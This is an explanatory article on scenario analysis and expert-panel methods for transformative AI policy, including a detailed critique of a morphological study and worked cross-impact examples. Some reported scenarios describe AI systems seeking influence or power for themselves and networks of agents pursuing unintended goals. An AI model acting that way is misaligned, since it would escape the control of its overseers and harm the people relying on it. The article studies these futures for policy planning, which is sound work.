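# Scenario analysis and policy studies on transformative AI in peer-reviewed journals: methods and limits

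## What is scenario analysis, and how does it differ from forecasting?

Scenario analysis is a way of thinking about an uncertain future by describing several forms it could take. American military planners developed it in the 1950s, the oil company Royal Dutch Shell took it up around 1970, and businesses, governments and academics now use it for subjects ranging from climate change to employee insurance. A newer branch concerns transformative AI, roughly meaning AI that changes society as much as electricity did. Researchers in this branch publish their scenarios in academic journals and draw policy lessons from them.

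A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, offered as plausible and not as a prediction. Writers on the method have complained since the 1960s that the word is used confusingly. To find a shared definition, Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, collected 405 statements of the form "a scenario is" or "scenarios are" from the planning literature and analyzed the wording of the 77 that defined the term. "Future" appeared 85 times, "possible" 26, "plausible" 19 and "story" 18. They concluded that a scenario is a consistent, plausible narrative about the future and about forces outside the planner's control, and that it belongs to a set of meaningfully different scenarios. Much of the literature they used came from one school of planners, so some of the agreement they found is agreement within that school.

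A forecast states what will happen, or how probable it is, so it can later be scored against the outcome. Wack (1985) recalls in *Scenarios* that in the summer of 1981 the median forecast of five prominent economists was for the American economy to grow by 2.1% in 1982. It shrank by 1.8%. A common measure for probabilistic forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). A forecaster who gave an event a 70% probability scores 0.09 if it occurs and 0.49 if it does not, and lower is better. A scenario gives no probability to score, and its author isn't wrong if the events never happen, because the author never claimed they would. This gives scenario writers a good deal of freedom and makes them hard to hold to account.

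In practice people use the word more loosely. Börjeson, Höjer and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sort scenarios by the question a user wants answered:

- Predictive scenarios answer "what will happen?", either outright or on a condition. If electricity prices double, how many data centres will companies build?
- Explorative scenarios answer "what can happen?" Some vary only what lies outside the user's control, such as the pace of AI progress as a small country's ministry sees it. Others vary the user's own strategy as well.
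- Normative scenarios answer "how can a specific target be reached?" The planner fixes the end, say an economy in which machines do most of the work and nobody is poor, and looks for a route to it. Working backwards from the end is called backcasting.

Börjeson and colleagues count predictions as a type of scenario only because many practitioners do, and they concede that early scenario developers would not have used the word this way. Much of the confusion between scenarios and forecasts comes from this broader usage. A conditional prediction is still a forecast, and anyone can check its accuracy once the condition is met.

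### From nuclear war to oil

Herman Kahn and colleagues began using scenarios in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the American military. Millett, in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, describes how Kahn laid out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union and so persuaded the Air Force that different sequences of events could have very different outcomes, some much worse than others. The term "scenario" came from theatre and cinema. Hollywood had replaced it with "screenplay", and Kahn reportedly liked the older term because it emphasised storytelling rather than forecasting.

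In 1967 two Shell planners, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, joined an exercise about the year 2000 that Kahn led at the Hudson Institute. Shell then planned with a computerised system that looked six years ahead and assumed that existing trends would continue. By September 1972 Wack's team was showing top management two families of scenarios. In the first, oil-producing states limited supply and prices rose steeply by the end of 1975. In the second, enough oil kept flowing, and the team wrote this family largely to show managers what they would have to believe to expect it. One version needed three miracles. The first was large discoveries in every oil province at once, when Shell's exploration staff put the chance at about 30% for each province separately.

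The disruption came in the autumn of 1973, earlier than the scenarios had assumed. Shell's reputation for foresight dates from then, but Wack reports that in the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. He concluded that well-made documents were not enough and that planners had to change how managers pictured the world.

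*Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history drawn from Shell's scenario archives, is less flattering. It treats the later retelling as myth-making and describes how Shell took its first scenarios to British and American policymakers to warn them of the threat from OPEC, the cartel of oil exporters. Later scenarios described a future in which oil companies did not face the natural limits that both OPEC and environmentalists were talking about. On this reading, scenarios were used to persuade from the start, whatever other purposes they had.

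### Why plausible and not probable?

Planners in Shell's tradition judge whether a scenario is plausible but decline to assign it a probability. Shell's reason was that probabilities must sum to one over a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, and nobody looking decades ahead can write that list. *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability* (Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde, 2023) adds two more reasons. The first is the economist John Maynard Keynes's view that there is no scientific basis for calculating any probability for matters such as the price of copper in twenty years' time. The second is that a probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A tennis spectator may say 50% for a match between two players she knows thoroughly and judges evenly matched, and also for a match between two players she has never heard of, but she would be much more willing to bet on the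 first.

Any detailed scenario is also improbable. If a scenario consists of ten independent developments, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten occur is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. A planner who ranked scenarios by probability would therefore favour the vaguest. Readers may also overestimate how likely a detailed scenario is. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a bare one, although adding details can never make a story more likely.

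Plausibility is a loose standard. Wiek, Withycombe Keeler and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, try to tighten it by asking whether there is enough evidence to consider a scenario "occurrable". Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* warns planners against considering only the most plausible cases, because history regularly produces events that observers would have dismissed beforehand. Some scenario methods also use numbers. Cross-impact analysis, for example, requires analysts to estimate how one event would change the chances of another. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, think it is no longer useful to treat plausibility and probability as an either/or choice.

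Those who want probabilities attached to scenarios have a point, at least where public money is concerned. A minister deciding how much to spend on guarding against an AI disaster needs some idea of how likely it is. A planner who gives no probabilities still judges likelihood when choosing which four of thousands of possible futures are worth writing down.

### A four-scenario grid for AI

In the 1980s, former Shell planners founded a consultancy, the Global Business Network, and simplified the company's laborious practice so that a busy management team could complete it. The approach is known as intuitive logics because it relies on a group's reasoning about cause and effect rather than on computation. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, found 23 variations of scenario technique in the literature, and this one, which uses two axes to define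 four scenarios, had become the default.

The group first fixes a question and a date. It lists the forces that could affect the answer, clusters them by cause and effect, and keeps the clusters that matter most. For each of these, it sets two outcomes that are as extreme as is plausible. It then picks the two clusters whose outcomes it is least sure of and writes a story for each of the four combinations of outcomes.

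Suppose a national AI regulator wants to know what staff and powers it will need in 2040. Its planners list chip supply, energy costs, military rivalry, public trust and a few dozen other factors. After some debate, they choose two axes: how fast AI capabilities grow and how far states cooperate.

| | States go their own way | States cooperate closely |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities grow slowly | "Patchwork": each country writes its own rules and companies move to the laxest, but regulators have years to notice mistakes and repair them. | "Air traffic": states agree on common safety standards before the most capable systems arrive, much as they did for civil aviation. |
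| Capabilities grow fast | "Race": governments fear falling behind, shorten safety tests and keep the results secret, so regulators learn of new abilities after release. | "Joint brake": the leading states inspect one another's computing centres and can halt a project together, which leaves great power with a few officials. |

The planners then expand each cell into a narrative with dates, actors and motives. "Race" might begin with an export ban in 2031 and progress to an accident in 2034 whose cause neither government will disclose. The planners then assess the regulator's options in all four scenarios. Having its own testing staff would be useful in every scenario, but a corps of treaty inspectors would be useful only in those in the right-hand column.

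The exercise takes a few days, but the axes are not independent. Fast growth might frighten governments into cooperating or tempt them to race, and the grid cannot show that link. It also reduces the questions of who owns the systems and whether the public tolerates them to background detail. Wack had drawn such a grid at Shell's French company in 1970, crossing the supply of natural gas with the state's regime for oil, and found that it produced only obvious, simplistic and conflicting strategies. He saw a grid of obvious uncertainties as a first step towards finding out which outcomes were already settled, not as a basis for a decision.

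Companies still build scenarios around two uncertainties. *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, by Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, describes an exercise in early 2025 in which Unum, a British insurer that sells employee benefits, built scenarios for 2040. The scenarios differed in whether AI would mainly displace jobs or create skilled ones, and in how far the government would intervene in the labour market. Unum developed three alternatives to the future its executives already assumed, in which AI caused only moderate disruption.

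Both the regulator's grid and the insurer's treat AI progress as an outside force. This is reasonable for an insurer, but much less so for the government of a country that houses leading AI companies, because the speed of growth depends partly on that government's own decisions about chips, energy and research funding. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society mainly adapts to it, with little say in its direction. People can draw such a grid without holding this view, but they can easily slip into it as they do so.

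### What makes AI "transformative"?

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, used "transformative AI" to mean AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Other writers used the term so broadly that it became hard to say what it excluded. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019; published in *Futures* in 2022) divides it into three levels, according to how broad and how extreme the change is. All three require "practically irreversible change", meaning change that no group could undo even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. Electricity meets the test, because removing it now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life.

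Narrowly transformative AI permanently changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life and society, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did, and a general rise in productivity would be one sign of it. Radically transformative AI shifts the basic measures of human progress and well-being as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Karnofsky used "transformative" for what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call "radically transformative", so comparing two studies requires checking which usage each one follows. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, uses a different threshold, AI that replaces humans in at least half of all economically useful work.

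Two related terms describe what a machine can do, not how it affects society. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks, though there is no agreed threshold. Researchers at Google DeepMind grade AGI in levels. According to a summary by the think tank Convergence Analysis, a "competent" system outperforms at least half of skilled adults, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. In expert surveys, "high-level machine intelligence" means machines that outperform humans at every task.

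The effects of AI don't depend only on how capable a single system is. Many separate systems, none of them humanlike, could together take over most jobs, and a machine able to do everything would still change little until people used it. A term based on effects suits scenario writers because it leaves open which machine causes the change. The drawback is that calling a present system transformative is already a claim about the future. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define each level by the *potential* for change because nobody can confirm the change beforehand.

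### Why policy researchers use scenarios

The usual justification for scenario analysis goes back to David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, a society can still redirect it cheaply, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries, laws and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878 and still widely used, is a harmless example of a technology that became hard to change.

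Scenarios are meant to help with the first half of this problem. They let officials think through possible effects while the easier options are still open, though they cannot supply the missing knowledge. Anticipatory governance aims to give institutions a permanent capacity for this kind of thinking. David Guston and colleagues at Arizona State University developed the idea for nanotechnology in the 2000s, combining foresight with public engagement and social research inside laboratories. Selin's *Negotiating Plausibility* describes one of their projects, NanoFutures, which aimed to develop plausible visions of a society with nanotechnology, learn which ones the public preferred, and refine them in response.

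The dilemma also weakens the case for scenario analysis as a remedy. If early effects are unforeseeable, early scenarios will mostly describe the wrong effects. Advocates answer that the exercises aim to prepare institutions rather than to predict correctly. That answer is fair only if the exercises do make institutions better prepared, which is an empirical question.

### What can peer review check?

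Scenario studies of AI appear in both foresight journals and AI journals. The foresight journals *Futures* and *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* have published work on foresight methods since the late 1960s, and their reviewers tend to know those methods well. The AI journals include *AI and Society*, *AI and Ethics* and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, a technical journal that has also published large expert surveys. Much other work on AI futures is grey literature, which think tanks, governments and companies publish without journal review.

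Reviewers can check whether a paper describes its procedure well enough for others to repeat it, whether panel members had relevant expertise, whether the conditions in a scenario contradict one another, and whether the recommendations follow from the futures described. They cannot check those futures against the facts or tell whether the set omits the one that will occur. Wiek and colleagues therefore argue that knowledge about the future needs its own quality criteria, which depend on what the knowledge is for. Even when reviewers judge a scenario implausible, their judgment may reflect little more than their expectations at the time.

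Journal schedules add to the difficulty. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone first circulated their article in 2019. In the revised text, they name large language models as a plausible path to transformative AI, citing research from 2020.

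## How are scenarios built from combinations of conditions?

Morphological analysis can include more uncertainties than the two that fit on a two-axis grid. The analyst lists the dimensions of a problem, gives each dimension several possible conditions, and treats every combination of one condition from each dimension as a candidate future. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed the method in the 1940s and used it on jet engines, among other things. In the 1990s, Tom Ritchey and colleagues at Sweden's defence research agency adapted it to policy problems, using software to handle the combinations.

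The number of possible futures grows quickly as dimensions are added. Two dimensions with four conditions each give 16 futures, four such dimensions give 256, and ten give more than a million. That is too many for a panel to discuss, so analysts check whether each pair of conditions can hold together and discard every future containing a pair that cannot. This step, called cross-consistency assessment, requires only 96 checks for four dimensions with four conditions each. The analysts then write up a few of the remaining futures as stories.

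### From 46 conditions to four futures

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) applied a version of the method to advanced AI in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, which the journal *Futures* published in 2023. They split the subject into 14 dimensions. Six concern the technology, including how capable it becomes, how suddenly, and how many parties have it. Three concern the setting, including whether states race or cooperate. Five concern control, including who builds the first such system, in which part of the world, and under what rules. Each dimension has three or four conditions with written definitions. For example, the transition to advanced AI can be slow; moderate and uncontrolled; moderate and competitive; or fast, where "fast" means that a human-level system improves itself to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days.

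Four dimensions have four conditions each and ten have three, so there are 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 complete futures.

To find out which conditions mattered, the authors surveyed people at AI companies, universities, think tanks and security agencies, and on AI safety forums. Respondents rated how likely each condition was and how much impact it would have on society and security. The authors received 79 surveys on likelihood but only 42 on impact, because many respondents found impact hard to judge. On a scale from 0 to 1, a fast takeoff had the highest average impact (0.88), followed by an arms race (0.86) and AI systems that seek influence (0.84). "Impact" evidently meant disruption or harm, because strong international governance scored only 0.15. Respondents thought the most likely condition was that the United States or Europe would develop the first advanced system (0.78).

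The authors then combined the conditions in pairs by averaging their ratings. For example, AGI had an impact of 0.74 and a likelihood of 0.51, and a competitive takeoff had an impact of 0.50 and a likelihood of 0.55. The pair's impact is therefore (0.74 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.62, and its likelihood is (0.51 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.53. The authors removed pairs they considered redundant or inconsistent, which left 1,120 pairs.

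The authors then did a network analysis. They calculated how strongly the ratings of different conditions correlated, linked pairs with a correlation above 0.6, and used an algorithm to find tightly linked groups, of which there were two. One group contained fast takeoff, an arms race, weak governance and arrival within 20 years. The other contained cooperation, strong governance, widely shared technology and arrival after more than 40 years.

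The futures themselves came from k-means clustering, a standard technique for sorting data points into groups. The algorithm places a chosen number of centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. The user decides how many groups there will be. The authors chose four, sorted from the lowest scores to the highest, and wrote a narrative for each:

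- **Balancing Act.** Globalisation retreats, countries turn inward and AI improves only a little. An individual or small group finds a new approach that will take decades to mature, and advanced AI arrives after about 2062. The main danger is misuse, especially cyberattacks.
- **Accelerating Change.** Western technology giants consolidate their hold on whole industries and gain power at the expense of states. Moderately capable systems spread among several competing blocs, faster than institutions can adapt, and advanced AI arrives between about 2042 and 2062.
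- **Shadow Intelligent Networks.** No single machine is very capable, but many AI agents communicate across networks and adapt to one another, and general abilities emerge from the whole. The danger is that such a system pursues goals nobody intended. The dates are the same as in Accelerating Change.
- **Emergence.** An Asian power develops AI in secret during an arms race. Before 2042, a system built with today's methods suddenly makes far better use of existing computing power, and it seeks power for itself. The authors consider this the least likely future and the most damaging.

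### Do the conditions fit together?

The likelihood ratings cannot be probabilities, although Kilian and colleagues often give them as percentages. Respondents gave 0.42 to arrival within 20 years, 0.66 to arrival in 20 to 40 years and 0.43 to arrival after more than 40 years. These add up to 1.51, whereas the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can add up to at most 1. The written definitions overlap by a few years, but not nearly enough to explain the excess. The researchers had told respondents to judge each condition independently and described the exercise to them as a ranking. Read as a ranking, the ratings show that respondents found 20 to 40 years the most likely span, but a finance ministry could not use them to weigh one risk against another.

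Averaging the likelihoods of two conditions can overstate how likely they are to occur together. A pair cannot be more likely than its less likely condition, yet the pair of AGI (0.51) and competitive takeoff (0.55) gets 0.53. The average also does not reflect how the conditions affect each other, since respondents never judged two conditions together. As the authors define them, low capability (AI remaining roughly as capable as it is now) and fast takeoff (a leap to superintelligence) contradict each other, but their average likelihood is 0.36. Low capability and a slow transition, which fit together, average only 0.30.

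Clustering on such averages groups conditions that have similar scores, whether or not they fit together. Emergence is the clearest example, because in nine dimensions, including speed, timeline, race dynamics and region, it has the condition that respondents rated highest for impact. This probably explains why the catastrophe happens in Asia. Respondents gave development in the Asia-Pacific region an impact of 0.66, compared with 0.20 for development in the United States or Europe. The high score put Asia in the same group as the other high-impact conditions, although nobody had judged whether a fast takeoff was more likely there.

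Accelerating Change has the same problem in a milder form, since it combines fierce competition between blocs with fairly good safety standards and governance. Kilian and colleagues acknowledge that some of its conditions correlate negatively with the dominant ones and are "less intuitive", and they welcome this as a source of unusual combinations. They may be right, but a reader can't tell whether a surprising combination could occur or is only a product of the arithmetic.

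A consistency check should remove pairs of conditions that contradict each other, but judging by the paper's numbers, its check seems to have removed very few. The text mentions 47 conditions, but both the results table and the appendix list 46 in the 14 dimensions. Forty-six conditions form 46 × 45 / 2 = 1,035 pairs, fewer than the 1,120 that the authors clustered. Three further "superintelligence scenarios", such as the internet becoming a single intelligence, probably explain the difference. The appendix defines them outside the 14 dimensions, and some also appear in the network results. If they count as a fifteenth dimension, there are 1,119 pairs of conditions from different dimensions, one fewer than the authors reported. In that case, the authors clustered practically every possible pair and rejected none as contradictory. The only example they give of a pair removed as inconsistent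 is a condition paired with itself.

The four narratives still make sense because the authors supplied causes and motives themselves in the last step. Secrecy, an arms race and neglected safety do plausibly belong together, but most of the narratives' coherence comes from the writing. A good writer could have produced something similar from the ratings table without the algorithm. The survey results are interesting even without the clusters. Respondents rated a moderate transition above a fast one (0.55 against 0.45), and technology shared among several leading companies and countries above technology confined to one laboratory (0.66 against 0.38).

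### Judging each pair

*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024), by contrast, includes a full consistency check. It presents ten scenarios of Earth a thousand years from now, built to explore what traces of technology astronomers might look for on other planets. The scenarios start from three dimensions of society: the economy is one of scarcity or plenty; power lies with one ruler, a few, everybody or nobody; and society is hierarchical or distributed. This gives 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 combinations and 20 pairs of conditions from different dimensions.

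The authors scored each pair from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency) and rejected the eight that scored below 2, such as rule by one person paired with a distributed society. This left three of the 16 combinations: scarcity under one ruler, scarcity under a few rulers, and plenty shared by a self-governing, distributed society. For a second set of five technological dimensions, they scored 113 pairs and rejected 50, which reduced 360 combinations to 11. The language model Claude drafted arguments for and against each pair. The authors found some of its assessments wrong and made the final judgments themselves.

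Because the scores concern pairs, a reader can find the judgment that removed a given future and dispute it. For example, none of the three remaining societies combines plenty with a single ruler, although anyone who fears that AI could make a dictatorship both rich and secure would want that combination included. Rule by nobody disappeared altogether. The results also depend on the threshold. For the technological dimensions, the authors kept only pairs that scored 3, so a "moderately consistent" pair survived in one table but not in the other. This stricter rule kept the number of futures manageable, but it doesn't show whether the rejected futures could happen.

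Checking pairs can also miss impossible combinations, since three conditions may each be compatible with the other two but impossible all together. Compatibility is also a weak test, because a condition can be compatible with all the others even if nothing in the scenario would cause or sustain it.

### Conditions that support one another

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed cross-impact balances in 2001 to test whether the conditions in a scenario are consistent with one another. Experts judge how far each condition promotes or hinders every condition in the other dimensions, usually on a scale from −3 to +3 (Weimer-Jehle, 2009, *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*). They score each direction of influence separately, since rivalry between states may strongly weaken safety rules even if those rules barely affect rivalry. To test a scenario, the analyst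 takes one dimension at a time and adds up the scores that each possible condition in it receives from the rest of the scenario. The scenario is consistent if, in every dimension, the condition it contains has a total at least as high as any alternative.

Let Cᵢⱼ(a, b) be how strongly condition a in dimension i favors condition b in dimension j. A scenario z, with condition zᵢ in each dimension i, is consistent if Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) for every dimension j and every alternative condition l in that dimension.

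In a small example with invented scores, AI progress is fast or slow, states are rivals or cooperate, and safety rules are strict or loose. Each dimension has only two conditions, so a push of +2 towards one is −2 towards the other, and one column per dimension is enough.

| If this holds | Push towards fast progress | Push towards rivalry | Push towards strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | | +2 | +1 |
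| Slow progress | | −1 | −1 |
| Rivalry | +2 | | −3 |
| Cooperation | −1 | | +2 |
| Strict rules | −1 | −1 | |
| Loose rules | +2 | 0 | |

A scenario with fast progress, cooperation and strict rules roughly matches the "Joint brake" cell of the regulator's grid. No two of these conditions exclude each other, so a lenient pairwise check would accept it. But cooperation and strict rules together push progress by −1 − 1 = −2, towards slow, while fast progress and strict rules push states by +2 − 1 = +1, towards rivalry. Only the strict rules are supported by the other conditions (+1 + 2 = +3). On these judgments the scenario is therefore inconsistent, meaning that people could bring it about but it would not last.

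Two of the eight possible scenarios pass. One is a race with fast progress, rivalry and loose rules, and the other is a cautious world with slow progress, cooperation and strict rules. In both, the conditions reinforce one another.

The analyst can also work out what an inconsistent scenario would become by repeatedly switching its badly supported conditions to the better supported alternatives. If all of them switch at once, the joint brake becomes the race after four rounds. If only the most strongly contradicted condition switches, progress slows and the joint brake becomes the cautious world in a single step. Weimer-Jehle proves that such rules always yield the same set of consistent scenarios, but different rules may lead from the same starting point to different scenarios in that set. Where the joint brake would end up therefore depends on which conditions switch first, and the scores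 contain no information about that order.

In Weimer-Jehle's example, five acquaintances influence one another's opinions on a public question. Each can agree, disagree or be indifferent, which makes 3⁵ = 243 combinations, but only two are consistent. In both, Tom and Ray hold the same opinion, although neither directly influences the other. Their opinions are linked through the other acquaintances, so checking only the pair would not reveal the link.

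The results depend heavily on individual scores. If one expert thinks that fast progress would frighten states into cooperating and changes the +2 in the top row to −2, the race scenario is no longer consistent and only the cautious world remains. The direction of that effect is disputed for AI, so an analyst would have to run the calculation with both values and report both results. The number of judgments also grows quickly as conditions are added. A study with the 46 conditions of Kilian and colleagues would need 1,962 directed scores, two for each of the 981 pairs across dimensions, and a panel is unlikely to consider all of them carefully.

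### Mixing combinations with expert advice

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), published in July by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, presents five scenarios running into the early 2030s, each with more than one ending. In The Plateau, progress stalls for lack of good data. In Big AI, a few American companies come to dominate. The other three are Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. The report is grey literature, but the team documented its procedure in more detail than many journal articles do.

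The team listed 25 factors and kept nine, aiming to make them as causally independent as possible. It excluded public backlash and a crisis over Taiwan because it saw them as causes of the nine, and job losses because it saw them as a consequence. It then turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question with a threshold, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold, or whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, sign a binding agreement that restricts the most powerful models. The nine questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers.

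As the Centre for Future Generations describes, the team then discarded pairs and triplets of answers that it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Irrelevance, unlike the other two grounds, has nothing to do with what could happen. The team left out futures with powerful, freely downloadable models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. This choice is defensible for a warning exercise, but a minister deciding whether to restrict such models needs to see the futures in which they do good. The published Plateau scenario partly makes up for this. In one ending, open models keep prices low and features widely available, and in the other, a research collective breaks the safeguards on an open model and hackers use the unrestricted versions to cause havoc.

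Another rule rests on an unstated assumption that a clear front-runner would be American. The team ruled out combinations with no international agreement in which one developer is a clear front-runner, at least a year ahead of everyone else, but America's lead over China is less than a year. These conditions conflict only if the front-runner is American. If it is Chinese, America's lead is certainly less than a year, so the rule excludes every scenario in which a Chinese developer has a clear lead and there is no agreement.

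The four rules the team states leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The team grouped these into ten narratives by discussing which ones differed in ways that would matter for a decision, so most of the narrowing relied on judgment. Twenty experts from research, government and civil society then commented on drafts in writing and in online discussions. The team excluded people with direct ties to industry. The team compares this stage to a Delphi study, though a Delphi study keeps its participants anonymous.

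The first draft of Arms Race assumed that the competition would end in open conflict, but some experts thought a long, tense standoff more likely, so the team wrote both endings. The team also added a Take-off ending in which development is spread more widely, in response to new Chinese models with freely available weights. By then the scenarios had moved some way from the combinations of conditions they started as. Another team could follow every step and end up with different scenarios. The Centre accepts this, and presents its account as a transparent record and not as a method that others could replicate. The finished report places the five scenarios on two axes, the speed of progress and the concentration of development, in an arrangement very like the familiar grid.

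The Centre notes that the British government also used morphological analysis for its scenarios of AI in 2030. The updated edition, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), contains five futures for officials to test policies against. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, these futures are built from highly important and highly uncertain factors, including capability, safety and adoption.

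### Letting software choose the set

Morphological analysis and standard cross-impact balances both produce end states, such as the conditions that hold in 2050, and the analyst has to devise the path that leads to them. Researchers have begun to automate this step too. The 2026 paper *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* extends cross-impact balances with many random runs covering 2025 to 2050, each of which produces a linked sequence of scenarios.

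Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, start from events instead of conditions. The analyst writes a model that specifies who the actors are, what each wants, what each can do, and what must be true before they can do it. The analyst also names the "drivers", the facts whose final values distinguish one future from another, and limits the number of events a story may contain. The software searches for every combination of driver values that some acceptable story can reach, and returns one story for each. Stories that reach the same combination by different routes count as one, which keeps the set small and diverse.

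The software checks scenarios against rules based on the usual criteria for a good scenario. Every action must serve the actor's aims, respond to an earlier action, or lead to something that does, and it must connect with the rest of the story. Incompatible facts may not hold at the same time. Something the client cares about must change, and at least one driver must end somewhere the client does not expect. The software does not rank stories by likelihood, so familiar futures have no advantage.

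One trial modelled six countries, including Russia, Ukraine, Iran and the United States, as they stood on 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair may or may not be at war, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 conceivable outcomes. Limited to five events, the software reached eight of these outcomes. Five of the 15 pairs were at war in at least one of the eight. By the start of 2026, three of those five pairs had fought (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten had.

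Someone who picked five pairs at random would include all three wars only about 2% of the time. Random choice is an easy baseline to beat, though, because a newspaper reader in 2021 could have named several of the hostile pairs. The model was also built in 2026, when what had happened was already known, and the paper presents the comparison as an illustration, not an independent test. Peace could not be among the eight outcomes because it was the expected outcome, which the rules exclude. None of the eight had the war in Ukraine and the war between Iran and the United States going on at the same time, as happened in June 2025. Producing that combination required a budget of seven events.

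A second trial, on shipping routes, showed more plainly that the approach depends on the number of events and on what the model contains. The software found that shipping lines might avoid the Suez Canal, but with five events it could not reach the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024. For the Panama Canal, it could not produce the shipping company Maersk's response, which was to move cargo across the country by rail, because the model contained no railway.

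Neither trial concerns AI, which would probably be harder to model. For the conflict study, Abdelwahed and colleagues could draw on an established catalogue of the things states do to one another. They had no such catalogue for shipping, so they compiled 17 types of action from the research literature. Anyone running the program on AI policy would first have to list what laboratories, ministries, courts and AI systems can do, and any action left off that list would be missing from every scenario.

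## What can surveys and panels of experts show?

However a team combines its conditions, someone has to judge which ones are likely, important or compatible. Kilian and colleagues took these judgments from questionnaires. Authors who put dates into AI scenarios often rely on expert opinion too, because nobody has data on machines that do not exist yet. Researchers mainly collect such opinions either by surveying many people once or by questioning a smaller panel several times and letting its members react to one another.

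### The Delphi method

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s, at about the same time as the first scenarios. The aim is to get the benefits of a group discussion without letting the most senior or most talkative person decide the outcome. Panel members never meet and do not know who gave which answer.

Suppose a transport ministry wants to know when driverless lorries will carry half of the country's freight. In the first round, the organisers ask twenty specialists for a year and their reasons. The answers run from 2031 to 2070, with a median of 2042. The organisers then send everyone the median, the range containing the middle half of the answers (say 2037 to 2050) and an anonymous summary of the reasons. In the second round, the specialists may revise their answers, and those whose answers remain outside that range explain why. The one who said 2070 might point out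 that insurers refuse to cover night driving, which the engineers on the panel had not considered. The organisers circulate the new figures and arguments and repeat the procedure until the answers stop changing or the panel reaches a level of agreement fixed beforehand.

When the range of answers narrows, panel members may have learned from one another, or they may have drifted towards the median because they were tired of defending an unusual view. The figures look the same in both cases, so a reader needs the written reasons to tell them apart. There is little evidence on accuracy. Gruetzemacher (2019), in *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*, noted that academic tests of the method had often used students in place of experts, and found none that measured how well it forecasts technology.

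Agreement is the wrong goal for questions that have no correct answer, such as whether a government should restrict powerful AI models that anyone can download. Averaging the panel's answers could produce a policy that nobody proposed. In 1970 Murray Turoff described a variant of the Delphi method for such questions, the Policy Delphi. Its organisers want a full list of options with the best case for and against each, so they recruit people who are likely to disagree. Members typically rate how desirable each option is separately from how feasible or probable it is, and give their arguments. A split panel is useful because it can show a minister whether opponents of a measure dislike its purpose or merely doubt that it would work, which an average would conceal.

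### A panel on European AI rules

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, report what they believe is the first Policy Delphi on the governance of AI itself. They wanted to know what would keep European regulation useful as the technology changes, above all the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024. In April 2024 they invited 203 experts from EU institutions, universities, think tanks and companies. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second. Twelve people answered both, so 29 took part. Only three participants worked in industry, two in the first round and one in the second.

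In the first round, the panel rated eight statements about the future on two five-point scales, from very undesirable to very desirable and from very unlikely to very likely. The average scores were:

| Statement | Desirable | Probable |
|---|---|---|
| Robust global AI governance exists by the end of the decade | 4.38 | 2.91 |
| The EU creates citizen panels or similar ways to take part in AI governance | 4.14 | 2.82 |
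| Public digital infrastructure and open-source systems become a core part of the EU's success | 3.95 | 3.09 |
| The European AI Office becomes a powerful enforcement agency within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach proves future-proof | 3.70 | 3.10 |
| Safety concerns lead to severe restrictions on larger and more capable models | 3.33 | 2.68 |
| EU regulation hinders innovation and drives companies and skilled workers away | 1.86 | 2.64 |
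| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up | 1.67 | 4.18 |

The panel rated all six developments it favored as more desirable than probable, and the two it feared as more probable than desirable. Ojanen and colleagues call this pattern a "desirability-probability gap". Among the favored developments, the gap was widest for global governance and citizen participation.

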